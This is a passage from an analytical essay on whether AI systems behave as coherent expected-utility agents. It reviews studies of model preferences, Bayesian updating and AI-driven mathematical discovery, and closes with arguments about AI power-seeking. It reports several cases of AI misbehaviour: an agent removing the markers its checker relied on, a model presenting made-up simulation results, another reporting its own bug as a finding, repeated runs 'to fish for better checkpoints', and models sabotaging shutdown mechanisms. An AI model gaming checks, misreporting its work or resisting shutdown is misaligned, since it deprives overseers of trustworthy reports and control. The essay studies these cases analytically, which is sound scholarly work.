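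The entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. The panel could detect better work when there was some, as the other comparisons show:

| Comparison | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome at stake, against a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
| Prompt urges the model to do well, against no urging | 76.8% |
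| "World-class" writer or translator, against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause at stake, against no cause | 40.5% |

Urging the models to do well improved their work, so they weren't already trying their hardest. This counts against the defence of the utility reading that a model would try its hardest to save any group of people because saving any of them is good. The models also did no better when offered a favourite outcome than when offered nothing. An agent that cared about the result and preferred to avoid effort should work harder when more is at stake.

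A better defence is that a conscientious translator doesn't do worse work when the client supports a less appealing charity. Developers train models to be helpful whatever the task, which could outweigh any effect of their preferences. The models might also doubt that the sponsor exists. These can't be the whole explanation, since the harmful causes did affect the work, but Zhou and Ackerman chose those causes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them. They also mention earlier work by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on their performance.

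So a coherent ranking can guide what a model says it wants or recommends without acting as an incentive. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models gave lower rankings to futures in which their own strong preferences had been reversed. Bostrom would expect this from an agent that protects its goals, but here too, a model can rank a future low without trying to prevent it, and Mazeika and colleagues don't claim that the models resisted anything.

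### The price of a hotel room

Developers also use language models to estimate what a customer wants. The customer describes their tastes in ordinary words, the model converts these into dollar values, and another program picks the best flight or hotel. This works properly only if the values fit a single utility function. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do for flights, apartments and hotels, using six models.

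In a made-up example, room A costs $100, room B $150 and room C $200. The researchers can ask the model how much more B could cost before the customer would be indifferent between A and B. If the model's answer is $20, B is the better deal by $20. If its answers also make C a better deal than B by $10, C should be a better deal than A by $30. The first consistency check compares this $30 with the model's direct answer about A and C.

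The second check uses a different kind of question, which asks for the most that the customer would pay for each room. Suppose the model answers $160 for A and $250 for C. These amounts are $60 and $50 above the listed prices, so A is the better deal by $10. If the model has just answered that C is better by $30, no single set of values fits both answers. A program that uses one kind of question would book a different room from a program that uses the other.

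Ford and colleagues found large inconsistencies, especially between the two kinds of question. They averaged repeated answers, so random variation doesn't explain the result. But the models were judging what a described customer would pay, and a model with consistent preferences of its own might be bad at that. People, too, can state prices that don't fit their choices. The study is still a useful corrective to Mazeika and colleagues, because expected utility depends on how much better one outcome is than another, and an agent can be quite inconsistent about that even if it ranks outcomes consistently.

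### Patients who don't exist

Another group of experiments tests whether models' beliefs change as Bayes' rule requires. A language model can learn a pattern from examples in its prompt without further training, which researchers call *in-context learning*. Several researchers had suggested that this is approximately Bayesian inference. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) looked for a requirement that any Bayesian learner must meet.

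They illustrate it with a trial of a headache drug on 100 patients, 50 of whom have finished. A model reads these results and predicts how the other 50 will do. Suppose it gives the next patient a 60% chance of recovery. It could instead invent a result for that patient, add it to the data and predict the one after. Its prediction might rise to 62% if the invented patient recovers and fall to 57% if not. The average is still 60%, since

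0.6 × 62% + 0.4 × 57% = 60%

Under the *martingale property*, a model's predictions should not change on average when it adds patients it has invented to its data, because those patients provide no evidence. Falck and colleagues found that Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 violated this property in some settings. In one example, a model's predictions stayed stable over short runs of invented data but drifted over longer ones.

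All four models are now old, but some later studies found similar problems over long interactions. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared how models' beliefs changed during games with how Bayes' rule says they should change. In early rounds, the beliefs that researchers read from inside the models followed Bayes' rule more closely than the beliefs the models stated, but both drifted away from it as the game went on. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, gave models evidence over several turns of conversation and found that getting better at inferring a hidden quantity didn't reliably make them better at predicting what would happen next.

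### One conversation or many

The most encouraging results are from October 2026. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) first asked three models for probabilities of future events and looked for Dutch books in the answers. One question was whether the next Spider-Man film would score at least 95% on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. Suppose a model gives this a probability of 30%, but gives only 25% to a score of at least 90%. Someone can sell the model a ticket that pays £1 if the film scores at least 95% for 30p, and buy from it a ticket that pays £1 if the film scores at least 90% for 25p. Whenever the first ticket pays out, the second does too, so the model loses at least 5p whatever the score.

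When Filbry and colleagues asked related questions in separate conversations, more than half of the sets of answers could usually be exploited in this way. When they asked the questions in one conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 (31B). The models seem able to keep their probabilities consistent when they can see their earlier answers. Whether they are coherent therefore depends on what counts as the agent. A single conversation may be hard to exploit, but a company that runs thousands of copies of a model could lose money to someone who bets with one copy after another.

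Filbry and colleagues then tested belief updating in two games. In the first, a version of Twenty Questions, the model tries to identify an animal. In the second, it tries to identify a protein in an invented world with eight kinds of protein and six possible experiments. The prompt gives all the probabilities needed to apply Bayes' rule. The researchers compared the model with an ideal Bayesian that chose its own questions or experiments.

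Models that answered without reasoning did badly at both. By the end they gave the correct answer at least 30 percentage points less probability than the ideal Bayesian did. In the protein game, newer models often picked the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability. With reasoning, they calculated almost exactly the right credences, and Gemma 4 (31B) did as well as the ideal Bayesian. In the animal game, Gemma's beliefs stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

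A harder version of the protein game has no exact formula for the probabilities, so a player needs to simulate the experiments many times and count the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this, but when it couldn't run code, it sometimes reported made-up results as if it had run the simulation. Once it could run code, it wrote a proper simulation and matched the ideal Bayesian.

These results show that a model can do Bayesian inference when somebody sets up the problem and gives it the tools, but the failures without reasoning suggest that it doesn't form beliefs this way in general. The protein game also listed every hypothesis in advance, while the animal game let the list change. After each question, the program dropped some animals, let the model add others, and judged the resulting list against every answer so far, with no animal favoured at the start. This is close to what Wenmackers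 and Romeijn recommended for the food inspector. The program used Bayes' rule to score the animals, but the new ones came from the model's knowledge of zoology.

### Learning from a Bayesian's mistakes

Developers can also train a model to act more like a Bayesian. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied models that Linlu Qiu and colleagues had trained to recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights to a customer, then learns which one the customer wanted. It has to work out how much the customer cares about price, duration, departure time and number of stops.

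One version of the model was trained on the customers' actual choices, and another on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian, which were sometimes wrong because there wasn't yet enough evidence of the customer's tastes. On new customers, the second version agreed with the ideal Bayesian 84% of the time and the first 69%, while the untrained model was close to the one in three expected from guessing. This comparison favours the second version, which was trained to agree with the ideal Bayesian. Still, imperfect recommendations could plausibly be better training data, because a customer's choice early in a conversation may depend on tastes that nobody could have inferred, whereas the Bayesian's recommendation shows what to conclude from the evidence so far.

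The two versions also made different kinds of mistakes. When the Bayesian-trained model was wrong, it gave the ideal Bayesian's second choice an average probability of 52% and its last choice 17%. When the other version was wrong, it gave them 48% and 26%.

Tsvilodub and colleagues then looked inside the models for something like credences about the customer's tastes. They could read these from the middle layers of both trained models, more accurately in the Bayesian-trained one, but not from the untrained model. Changing the stored beliefs affected the Bayesian-trained model's recommendations to some extent. Copying that model's beliefs into the other trained model made the latter's recommendations more Bayesian, though still not as good as the Bayesian-trained model's.

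This is stronger evidence than a record of choices, because it shows a model partly using something that works like a credence. But the researchers couldn't trace the effect to any single layer or position in the text. The task is also a very small world, with four features and five possible weights for each.

### Ten answers to one question

The studies described so far test whether models choose and update consistently. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they fail consistently. Two of its authors work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. A capable AI could do harm because it steadily pursues the wrong goal, or because its behaviour is erratic and serves no goal, which would look more like an industrial accident.

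To separate the two, they split a model's error into *bias*, the part that is the same every time, and *variance*, the part that changes from one attempt to the next:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose a model answers a four-option question ten times, choosing the correct option, A, four times and B six times. Under one common scoring rule, each wrong answer has an error of 2, 1 for choosing the wrong option and 1 for missing the right one, so the average error is 1.2. The bias is the error of the model's average answer, 40% A and 60% B, compared with 100% A, which is 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72. The remaining 0.48 is variance. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance, here 40%.

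| Ten answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| A four times, B six times | 1.20 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40% |
| A four times; B, C and D twice each | 1.20 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |
| A nine times, B once | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

Hägele and colleagues mainly used a different formula for the split, but this one gave the same overall pattern. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, real software repairs, and questions about how an AI should behave in risky situations. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question.

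Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning, or with the number of actions it took. Part of the reason is that models reason for longer about harder questions. But when the researchers split the answers to each question by length of reasoning, those with longer reasoning were still more incoherent, though about equally accurate. Telling a model to think harder, however, improved accuracy and, in most models, slightly reduced incoherence.

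Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions, but their incoherence stayed the same or rose on the hardest ones (this trend was noisy). In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks of various sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger networks made smaller errors, but their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

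The last row of the table is a reason for some caution about scale. A model that gets nine answers out of ten right has an error-incoherence of 90%, because an occasional mistake is almost all variance. When a model's wrong answers to a question are all the same, its error-incoherence on that question is 1 minus its error rate. So if a smaller model always gets a hard question wrong and a larger one sometimes gets it right, the larger model has the higher error-incoherence even though it is more accurate. This may explain some of the rise on hard questions, but not the effect of longer reasoning, since the longer and shorter answers were about equally accurate.

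Averaging several of o4-mini's answers also reduced variance, roughly in inverse proportion to the number averaged. That is easy with exam questions, but an agent that has sent an email or deleted a file can't average over several attempts. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect variance to build up over long tasks. They also warn about a bias that their tests weren't designed to find. If developers train a model towards a badly chosen objective, as it becomes more capable, nearly all its remaining error could come from pursuing that objective well.

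Developers have since released much more capable models than any of these, so the measurements are already out of date, though the method isn't. A more basic objection is that variance in errors on set tasks may not measure whether a system is pursuing a goal. Bias can only be measured against a target, so the researchers used tasks with known right answers. But a model whose real aim is to impress its grader, for example, might give ten different confident answers when asked ten times about physics it doesn't understand. Those answers would look like a hot mess when scored for correct physics, but might show hardly any variance when scored by how much they impressed the grader.

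## What AI systems have invented and proved

Tasks with known answers can show how often a machine makes mistakes, but not whether it can find something nobody knew. Long before language models, researchers studied machine discovery with programs that searched by trial and error, some of which did best when they had no target.

### Mazes with the exit behind a wall

In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), the computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The robot could sense nearby walls and the rough direction of the exit. In the ordinary version, a program scored each network by how close its robot finished to the exit, then bred new networks from the high scorers, with small random changes. The harder maze was deceptive because some dead ends came close to the exit, while the real route first led away from it.

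*Novelty search* ignored the exit. It scored a robot by how far its final position x was from the k nearest final positions of other robots, including some from earlier generations:

novelty(x) = (1/k) × (sum of the distances from x to its k nearest neighbours)

A robot scored 2 if its nearest neighbours finished an average of 2 units away, and 30 if it reached an empty corridor 30 units from the others. As more robots finished in a dead end, the score for finishing there fell, so the search moved on.

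Lehman and Stanley ran each method 40 times. In the harder maze, novelty search found a solution in 39 runs, choosing networks at random found one in 4, and rewarding closeness to the exit found one in 3. In an easier maze, novelty search and rewarding closeness both always worked, but novelty search needed about a third as many trials.

Roli and colleagues argued that a robot can solve a problem only by luck when none of the steps looks like progress. These robots did much better than luck, but they had a small space to explore. When Lehman and Stanley opened the maze's outer wall, robots could score well by wandering around outside the maze, and novelty search lost most of its advantage. The researchers had also defined "different" as finishing in a different place. If they had compared wheel movements instead, the program might have found thousands of ways to spin on the spot.

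### New to whom?

Hughes and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, turned this interest in novelty into a formal definition in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024). A system produces a series of things, such as designs or game strategies, and an observer tries to predict them. Let L(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

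- Novelty: for any t and any later T, there is a still later T′ with L(t, T′) > L(t, T). What the observer has learned so far eventually becomes a worse guide.
- Learnability: if t < t′ < T, then L(t′, T) < L(t, T). Seeing more of the series helps the observer predict what comes later.

One of the paper's examples of an open-ended system is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its later versions would have surprised someone who had studied the early ones, but people have improved their own play by studying those later versions. A television showing random static is not open-ended, because once the observer has learned how often each shade appears, the static gets neither harder nor easier to predict.

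Whether something is open-ended can depend on the observer. A series of ever better aircraft might be open-ended for an engineering student but not for a mouse, which would learn nothing from it. AlphaGo counts as open-ended even though people gave it the goal of winning.

### Programs that improve programs

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, brought language models into this kind of search. A person supplies a starting program and another program that scores it. Language models suggest changes to the code, the scoring program tests each new version, and AlphaEvolve keeps a varied collection of good versions to build on.

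AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The standard method takes 64, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve's developers also tried it on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer in about three quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from May 2025, applied the idea to an AI agent's own code. Its name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's earlier proposal for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Jenny Zhang and colleagues tested the changes instead of requiring proof. Their agent edited its own tools and working methods, and they kept an archive of the resulting agents, including mediocre ones that might lead to better ones. After 80 rounds, the share of real software problems the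 system solved had risen from 20% to 50%.

This is a modest version of the self-rewriting machine Omohundro predicted. The underlying language model never changed, and the agent was improving its test results rather than the consistency of its preferences. In both projects, people supplied the evaluator, which could be wrong. When Zhang and colleagues tried to stop the agent from pretending to have used tools, one version got a perfect score by removing the markers the checking program relied on.

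### The mathematics of 2026

By the following year, AI was solving problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, used Wikipedia's lists to count how many famous open problems people had solved each year. There were about three a year from 2015 to 2025, none of them with AI. In 2026 there were 13, all with AI. Some of the best known are:

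| Month | Question | Answer | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Was Paul Erdős right about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart? | No | OpenAI |
| July | Can a certain kind of polynomial formula always be undone by another polynomial formula (the Jacobian conjecture)? | No | Levent Alpöge, with AI |
| September | Can the Navier–Stokes equations for moving fluids break down into infinities? | Yes | OpenAI |
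| October | Must the time needed for the hardest logic puzzles grow exponentially (the Exponential Time Hypothesis)? | No | OpenAI |
| November | How fast must the work of multiplying two n×n grids of numbers grow? | As n to the power 9/4 | OpenAI |

The October result means that puzzles like the host's guest list can be solved faster than most experts expected. It doesn't give a polynomial-time method for them, so the earlier hardness results still stand. OpenAI released hundreds of other solutions the same month. According to Pagel, just under half of OpenAI's results this year came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

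In November Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. The hypothesis limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be distributed. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and a standard formula overestimates this count by about 38,000. The hypothesis implies that the error there is at most about 1.1 million, and that as you count primes below larger numbers, this limit grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number you count up to.

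The proof consists of 175,187 Lean files, about 17 million lines in all. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran it through Lean's own checker and a second, independently written one, and neither found an error. He also confirmed, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. Two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the day after the announcement, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

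### Who had the ideas

Alpöge chose the problem, which had attracted him since he was a student. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from his account of how he and Claude solved it.

The argument descends from one that Sergei Stepanov devised for a simpler setting, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. To bound the number of points of a certain kind, Stepanov built a polynomial with a repeated zero at each one. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each point is a zero ten times over, there can be at most 100 points. But mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating, and nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number.

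Alpöge steered the work towards combining two ideas from a toy problem, one of which was itself new, and found a promising place to apply them. This led to chains of *theta lifts*, which are an existing way to carry functions from one highly symmetric setting to another. Each lift would imitate some of the repetition in Stepanov's zeros. For primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, or a thousand lifts for primes up to a million. Alpöge thought this would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs" and wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline of the work begins with a result about Stepanov's method that OpenAI had announced six weeks earlier.

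Alpöge supplied the direction and Claude supplied at least one decisive idea. This account comes from one participant, who works for Claude's developer, but he had little reason to play down his own part in solving such a famous mathematical problem.

An earlier attempt is documented in more detail. In August the software engineer Jarred Sumner asked Claude to attack the Riemann hypothesis, in a conversation that lasted 54 hours over three days. One copy of Claude coordinated the work and did almost no mathematics itself. According to Anthropic, it wrote instructions telling other copies what to attempt and which earlier reports to read. It also told them to test their arguments on a similar case where the hypothesis is known to fail, because an argument that "proves" the hypothesis there too must contain a mistake.

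The attempt failed, but one copy produced a new theorem about the zeros of Riemann's zeta function, whose positions control how the primes are distributed. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* reproduces the transcript. After 37 minutes of near-silence, the copy wrote out the whole argument and then ranked the ways it might be wrong, starting with "Too strong to be new". The coordinator replied, "my prior is that it's wrong." The theorem held up. The resulting paper lists Claude as its author, and credits Sumner with posing the problem and Claude with the argument. Anthropic calls the result an unintended by-product of Sumner's request, and says that Claude volunteered to write it up and recommended that a human number theorist check it.

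This looks a lot like Popper's conjecture and criticism, with the same model doing both. It also shows a little initiative, since Sumner hadn't asked for this theorem, though choosing a side result worth keeping takes much less initiative than choosing a research programme.

It is harder to say whether new concepts appeared. Stepanov's method and theta lifts already existed, although using such long chains of lifts to replace repeated zeros was new. In Boden's terms, Claude's work was combinational and exploratory. Whether it was also transformational may depend on what is in the code that nobody has read. Pagel expects the code to contain new techniques or connections between branches of mathematics. According to *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), Alpöge thinks that mathematicians still lack the right concepts and that any real difficulty is a sign of a bad set-up. On that view, somebody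 still has to find the definitions that would make the proof short.

A model can also do a lot of mathematics without contributing an original idea. In another project in August, Claude agents spent eleven days translating a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. Anthropic reports that people wrote none of the mathematics except the one-line statement of the theorem. Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the project is better evidence that the agents can do sustained, careful work than that they are creative.

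### A proof that nobody has read

A written version of the Riemann proof would run to about 250,000 pages. Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, estimates that one person would need more than 13 working years to read the Lean code.

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis that people can't understand misses the point of mathematics. A proof normally lets mathematicians see for themselves why a statement is true, and it contains ideas they can share, discuss and use elsewhere. De Toffoli and Duede accept that human proofs often have gaps and small mistakes, but people can find and repair these because they understand the proofs. A year earlier, the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg had said he wouldn't count a huge Lean proof of the hypothesis as a proof.

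Cutts replies that anyone who accepts Lean as a reliable checker has to accept the result. The checking program is fairly simple, and people can read it even if they can't read the proof it checks. They also need to confirm that the Lean statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, as Rubinstein did.

Cutts is right that the hypothesis is proved. De Toffoli and Duede are right that mathematicians want more than that, and the number theorist Kevin Buzzard said after the announcement that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". That limits what people have gained from the proof so far, but it doesn't count against the machine's originality. People used willow bark for pain long before anyone could explain it, and whoever first tried it had still discovered something.

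The complaint does support the position of Deutsch, who cares more about explanations than results. It also fits Hughes and colleagues' definition, under which a stream of proofs that mathematicians can't learn from wouldn't be open-ended for them.

That problem may be temporary. Within days, researchers at Anthropic used Claude to shorten the proof to about 300,000 lines. Rubinstein used AI models to write a 265-page guide, though its 22 November draft still left thirteen steps unproved and relied on the Lean version for them. Claude's failures and partial successes in July and August had already been useful to people. Live Science's *'This is what happened with Claude and me'* reports that Youness Lamzouri, a number theorist at the University of Lorraine, confirmed Claude's progress that summer by a more intuitive route and then went further.

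AI has also become very good at finding errors in proofs. Around the time of Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo released a 940-page proof attempt written without AI. About ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean. They found 293 false statements and showed that the whole argument relied on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself. Evaluating ideas has turned out to be one of AI's strengths in mathematics, where a computer can check each step, although Boden expected it to be harder for AI than generating them.

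### Who asks the questions

Less than a week after the announcement, a colleague told the mathematician Olle Häggström that AI still wasn't creative, because it had never come up with a question on a par with the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, calls this moving the goalposts. He says the standard is almost impossible to meet by definition, because a problem takes years to become that famous and AI models have been capable of independent research-level mathematics for less than a year.

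This is a good answer to the colleague, but not to everyone who makes the demand. Felin and Holweg said in 2024 that formulating a problem takes more intelligence than solving one, and Deutsch's emphasis on choosing motivations also predates these proofs, so they did not change their standards in response. A fairer test would be whether specialists choose to work on a question without knowing where it came from, which would not take 167 years to find out.

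On 25 November, the Stanford physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted a candidate quantum theory of gravity that he had developed over months of close work with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This is the closest thing so far to the test that Altman put to Deutsch. But physicists have wanted such a theory for a century, so the model didn't have to identify a problem worth solving, which was the part Deutsch cared about most.

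### Research without an answer key

Mathematics suits AI because a computer can check whether an attempt has succeeded. Most research has no such check. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports a test of six models by Epoch AI, a research group. Epoch used tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. None of the models met the standard on any task, including the two at the top of Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

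*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an example from a slightly earlier round of the same project. GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' answers so severely that 22% of the runs produced no answer. Instead of raising the limit and starting again, it reported the failures as a key finding about the other models' abilities. Like the food inspector with contaminated test strips, it needed to consider a fault in its own equipment. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 led that round, each meeting 65% of the grading criteria on average. Models in the study could suggest promising research directions but were worse at turning them into experiments.

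In another Epoch test, reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a better way of training language models. They compared the results with a method from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. Fable 5's method gave no improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's method gave 15% of the human method's gain after allowing for its slower training, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5 still fell short when the researchers gave it the paper, so coming up with the idea wasn't the only obstacle.

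These results count against the view that AI can now do everything a researcher does, but they are weaker evidence of a permanent limit. Alpöge, an expert, steered an unreleased version of Claude, whereas Epoch's models worked alone. Epoch has already dropped one task, making basic charts, because a model could usually do it. People also reuse ideas all the time, as Alpöge and Claude did when they started from Stepanov's work.

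### Impossible, unlikely and untested

Some claims about what machines can't do are now false. Language models can do more than repeat reasoning from their training data, contrary to what Felin and Holweg thought in 2024, because nobody had written down a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for them to repeat. A machine trained to predict text and earn rewards can also suggest an idea that surprises an expert, so Deutsch's argument is wrong if it implies otherwise.

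Roli and colleagues could still technically defend the screwdriver argument by saying that Claude only made deductions within an ontology that people had given it, since every theorem follows from its axioms. But if deduction within a fixed ontology is enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis, being confined to one is not much of a handicap in mathematics. It might be a greater handicap in a workshop or a laboratory, where nobody can write down all the rules.

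The record provides little evidence for or against the claim that machines can't decide which questions are worth asking. People chose every famous problem in the table, often long before computers existed. That doesn't show that a machine couldn't have chosen them, and few people have tested whether one could.

These results also don't show that the systems are agents of the kind expected utility theory describes. Lean accepts a correct proof whether its author weighed probabilities, followed a hunch or got lucky. AlphaEvolve doesn't need credences about which programs will work, because it can run them. Novelty search solved mazes without having the exit as its objective. One could call novelty its utility, but the value of a given spot fell as more robots finished there.

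Claude's coordinator talked about its "prior", but using the word isn't the same as applying Bayes' rule. Mowshowitz reproduces a forecast in which Claude gave a 0.05% chance that an effort like Alpöge's would prove the hypothesis within 40 days. Claude later recognised that its biggest mistake was not treating the question itself as evidence. If people are 100 times as likely to ask such an oddly specific question when the proof already exists as when it doesn't, Bayes' rule raises 0.05% to nearly 5%.

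When Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't improve their training methods, they repeated nearly identical runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described this as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". This is the behaviour in these studies that looks most like maximising, because an agent that wanted only a high score would do the same. But Owen and Bye couldn't tell how far it was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

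## What the limits of the model imply for advanced AI

People draw different conclusions about advanced AI from the debate about expected utility. Some infer that it will maximise utility and therefore seek power. Others think that the case for catastrophic risk fails because the model does, or that machines without real agency or creativity will never have general intelligence. A few researchers think that if a capable agent needn't maximise utility, people might be able to build a safer kind.

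### Why a chess robot might want money

The inference from utility to power goes back to Omohundro:

1. Sufficiently advanced AI will maximise expected utility.
2. For almost any utility function, an agent can expect more utility if it has more power.
3. So sufficiently advanced AI will seek power, at people's expense if necessary.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro used "drives" to mean tendencies that an AI will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them, even if its goals are harmless. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a chess robot could use more computing power, as well as money to buy chess books and hire tutors. It also has a reason to make copies of itself and spread them out, in case one is destroyed. But it would still protect itself, because it can be surer of its own commitment to chess than of its copies'.

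Thornley and Bales give good reasons to doubt the premise that advanced AI will maximise expected utility. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) shares these doubts but grants the premise to see what follows. Tarsney represents ignorance about an agent's goals by giving the agent a random utility function that favours no outcome in advance. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of gambles among them.

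Suppose one door leads to tea and another to a choice between tea and coffee. An agent that prefers coffee takes the second door. One that prefers tea can take either, so if it tosses a coin, an agent with random preferences takes the second door 75% of the time. If the second door leads to a choice between coffee and juice instead, each of the three drinks is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, so it takes that door two times in three. Being switched off is like a door with only one outcome behind it, so by the same reasoning an agent with random preferences is more likely than not to avoid it.

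Some resources, such as money, might improve an agent's prospects whatever it wants. Tarsney proves that a random agent will almost certainly prefer a situation that expands its options in every direction, as such resources might, and will accept some risk to reach it.

Most real choices involve trade-offs, though. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise one outcome's chance to 25%, leaving about 8% for each of the rest. An agent that dreads one outcome and is equally happy with the others should rule out the one it dreads, because the other option would leave about an 8% chance of it. An agent that wants just one of the ten should raise that outcome's chance to 25%, because ruling out a different outcome would raise it to only about 11%. So we can't say which option a random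 agent is more likely to choose without knowing more about where its goals come from.

Both agents would want the power to bring about any outcome. Tarsney therefore thinks the argument predicts most about AI that has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power. It predicts much less about AI in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people have nowhere near that much power and seeking power is risky.

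In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also gave agents random desires and found that they tend to leave less to chance and to preserve the desires they have. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, reports that Gallow also found a tendency to keep options open, but doubts that this would lead AI to disempower people, because doing so could close off options by leaving the AI with fewer agents to deal with.

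Even the claim that a rational agent will preserve its desires is in dispute. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require this. Someone who gives up on becoming a doctor no longer has that end, so they aren't failing to take the means to it. But someone who still wants to be a doctor has a good reason not to take a pill they know would remove that desire.

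### Useful, wanted and wanted at any price

Thorstad's main objection is that power can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it, and an agent can pursue power without permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

Thorstad also criticises a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues that resembles the example of the doors. The theorem shows that under most ways of assigning rewards to states, keeping options open is at least as good as shutting down. Thorstad imagines adding "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave, where all it does is count sheep. Dreamland contains more options than anywhere else, so by the theorem's way of counting, most agents should go there. If they would,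 designers could easily make them harmless by adding Dreamland. If they wouldn't, because one way of counting sheep is much like another, the number of options doesn't reliably predict what agents will do.

I think this is a strong objection to predicting an AI's behaviour by counting possible goals. Developers don't draw an AI's goals at random, and Tarsney doesn't claim that they do. Whether an AI would sacrifice people for power depends on what else its training has led it to care about.

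The weaker conclusion, that AI will often have some reason to gain resources and keep running, doesn't require the AI to have fully coherent preferences. A charity's board may be unable to rank malaria nets against schools, but it still prefers £2 million to £1 million because it can buy more of both. An AI with similar gaps in its preferences would still have a use for more resources and for staying switched on.

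Some evidence of this comes from language models. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon describe an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave models a series of tasks and warned them that starting the next one would trigger a shutdown. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism so they could finish the tasks. Most were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which developers usually intend to take priority over a user's messages.

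Heylighen objects that evolved agents have no single overriding goal. People eat freely when they are hungry and follow their diets more closely when they are less hungry, and Heylighen expects truly intelligent AI to be just as flexible. That is a reason to doubt that such an AI would turn the planet into paperclips, but it does not rule out the AI seizing power, since many people with changeable and conflicting desires have done so.

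### Two senses of "intelligence"

The opposite inference starts from the model's failures. If the case for catastrophic risk assumes an AI that never questions its goal, and no truly intelligent agent is like that, perhaps there is little to fear. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, give a careful version of this argument. They reconstruct the case for risk as follows:

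1. People could realistically build superintelligent AI, and they wouldn't be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. So superintelligent AI poses a risk to humanity's existence.

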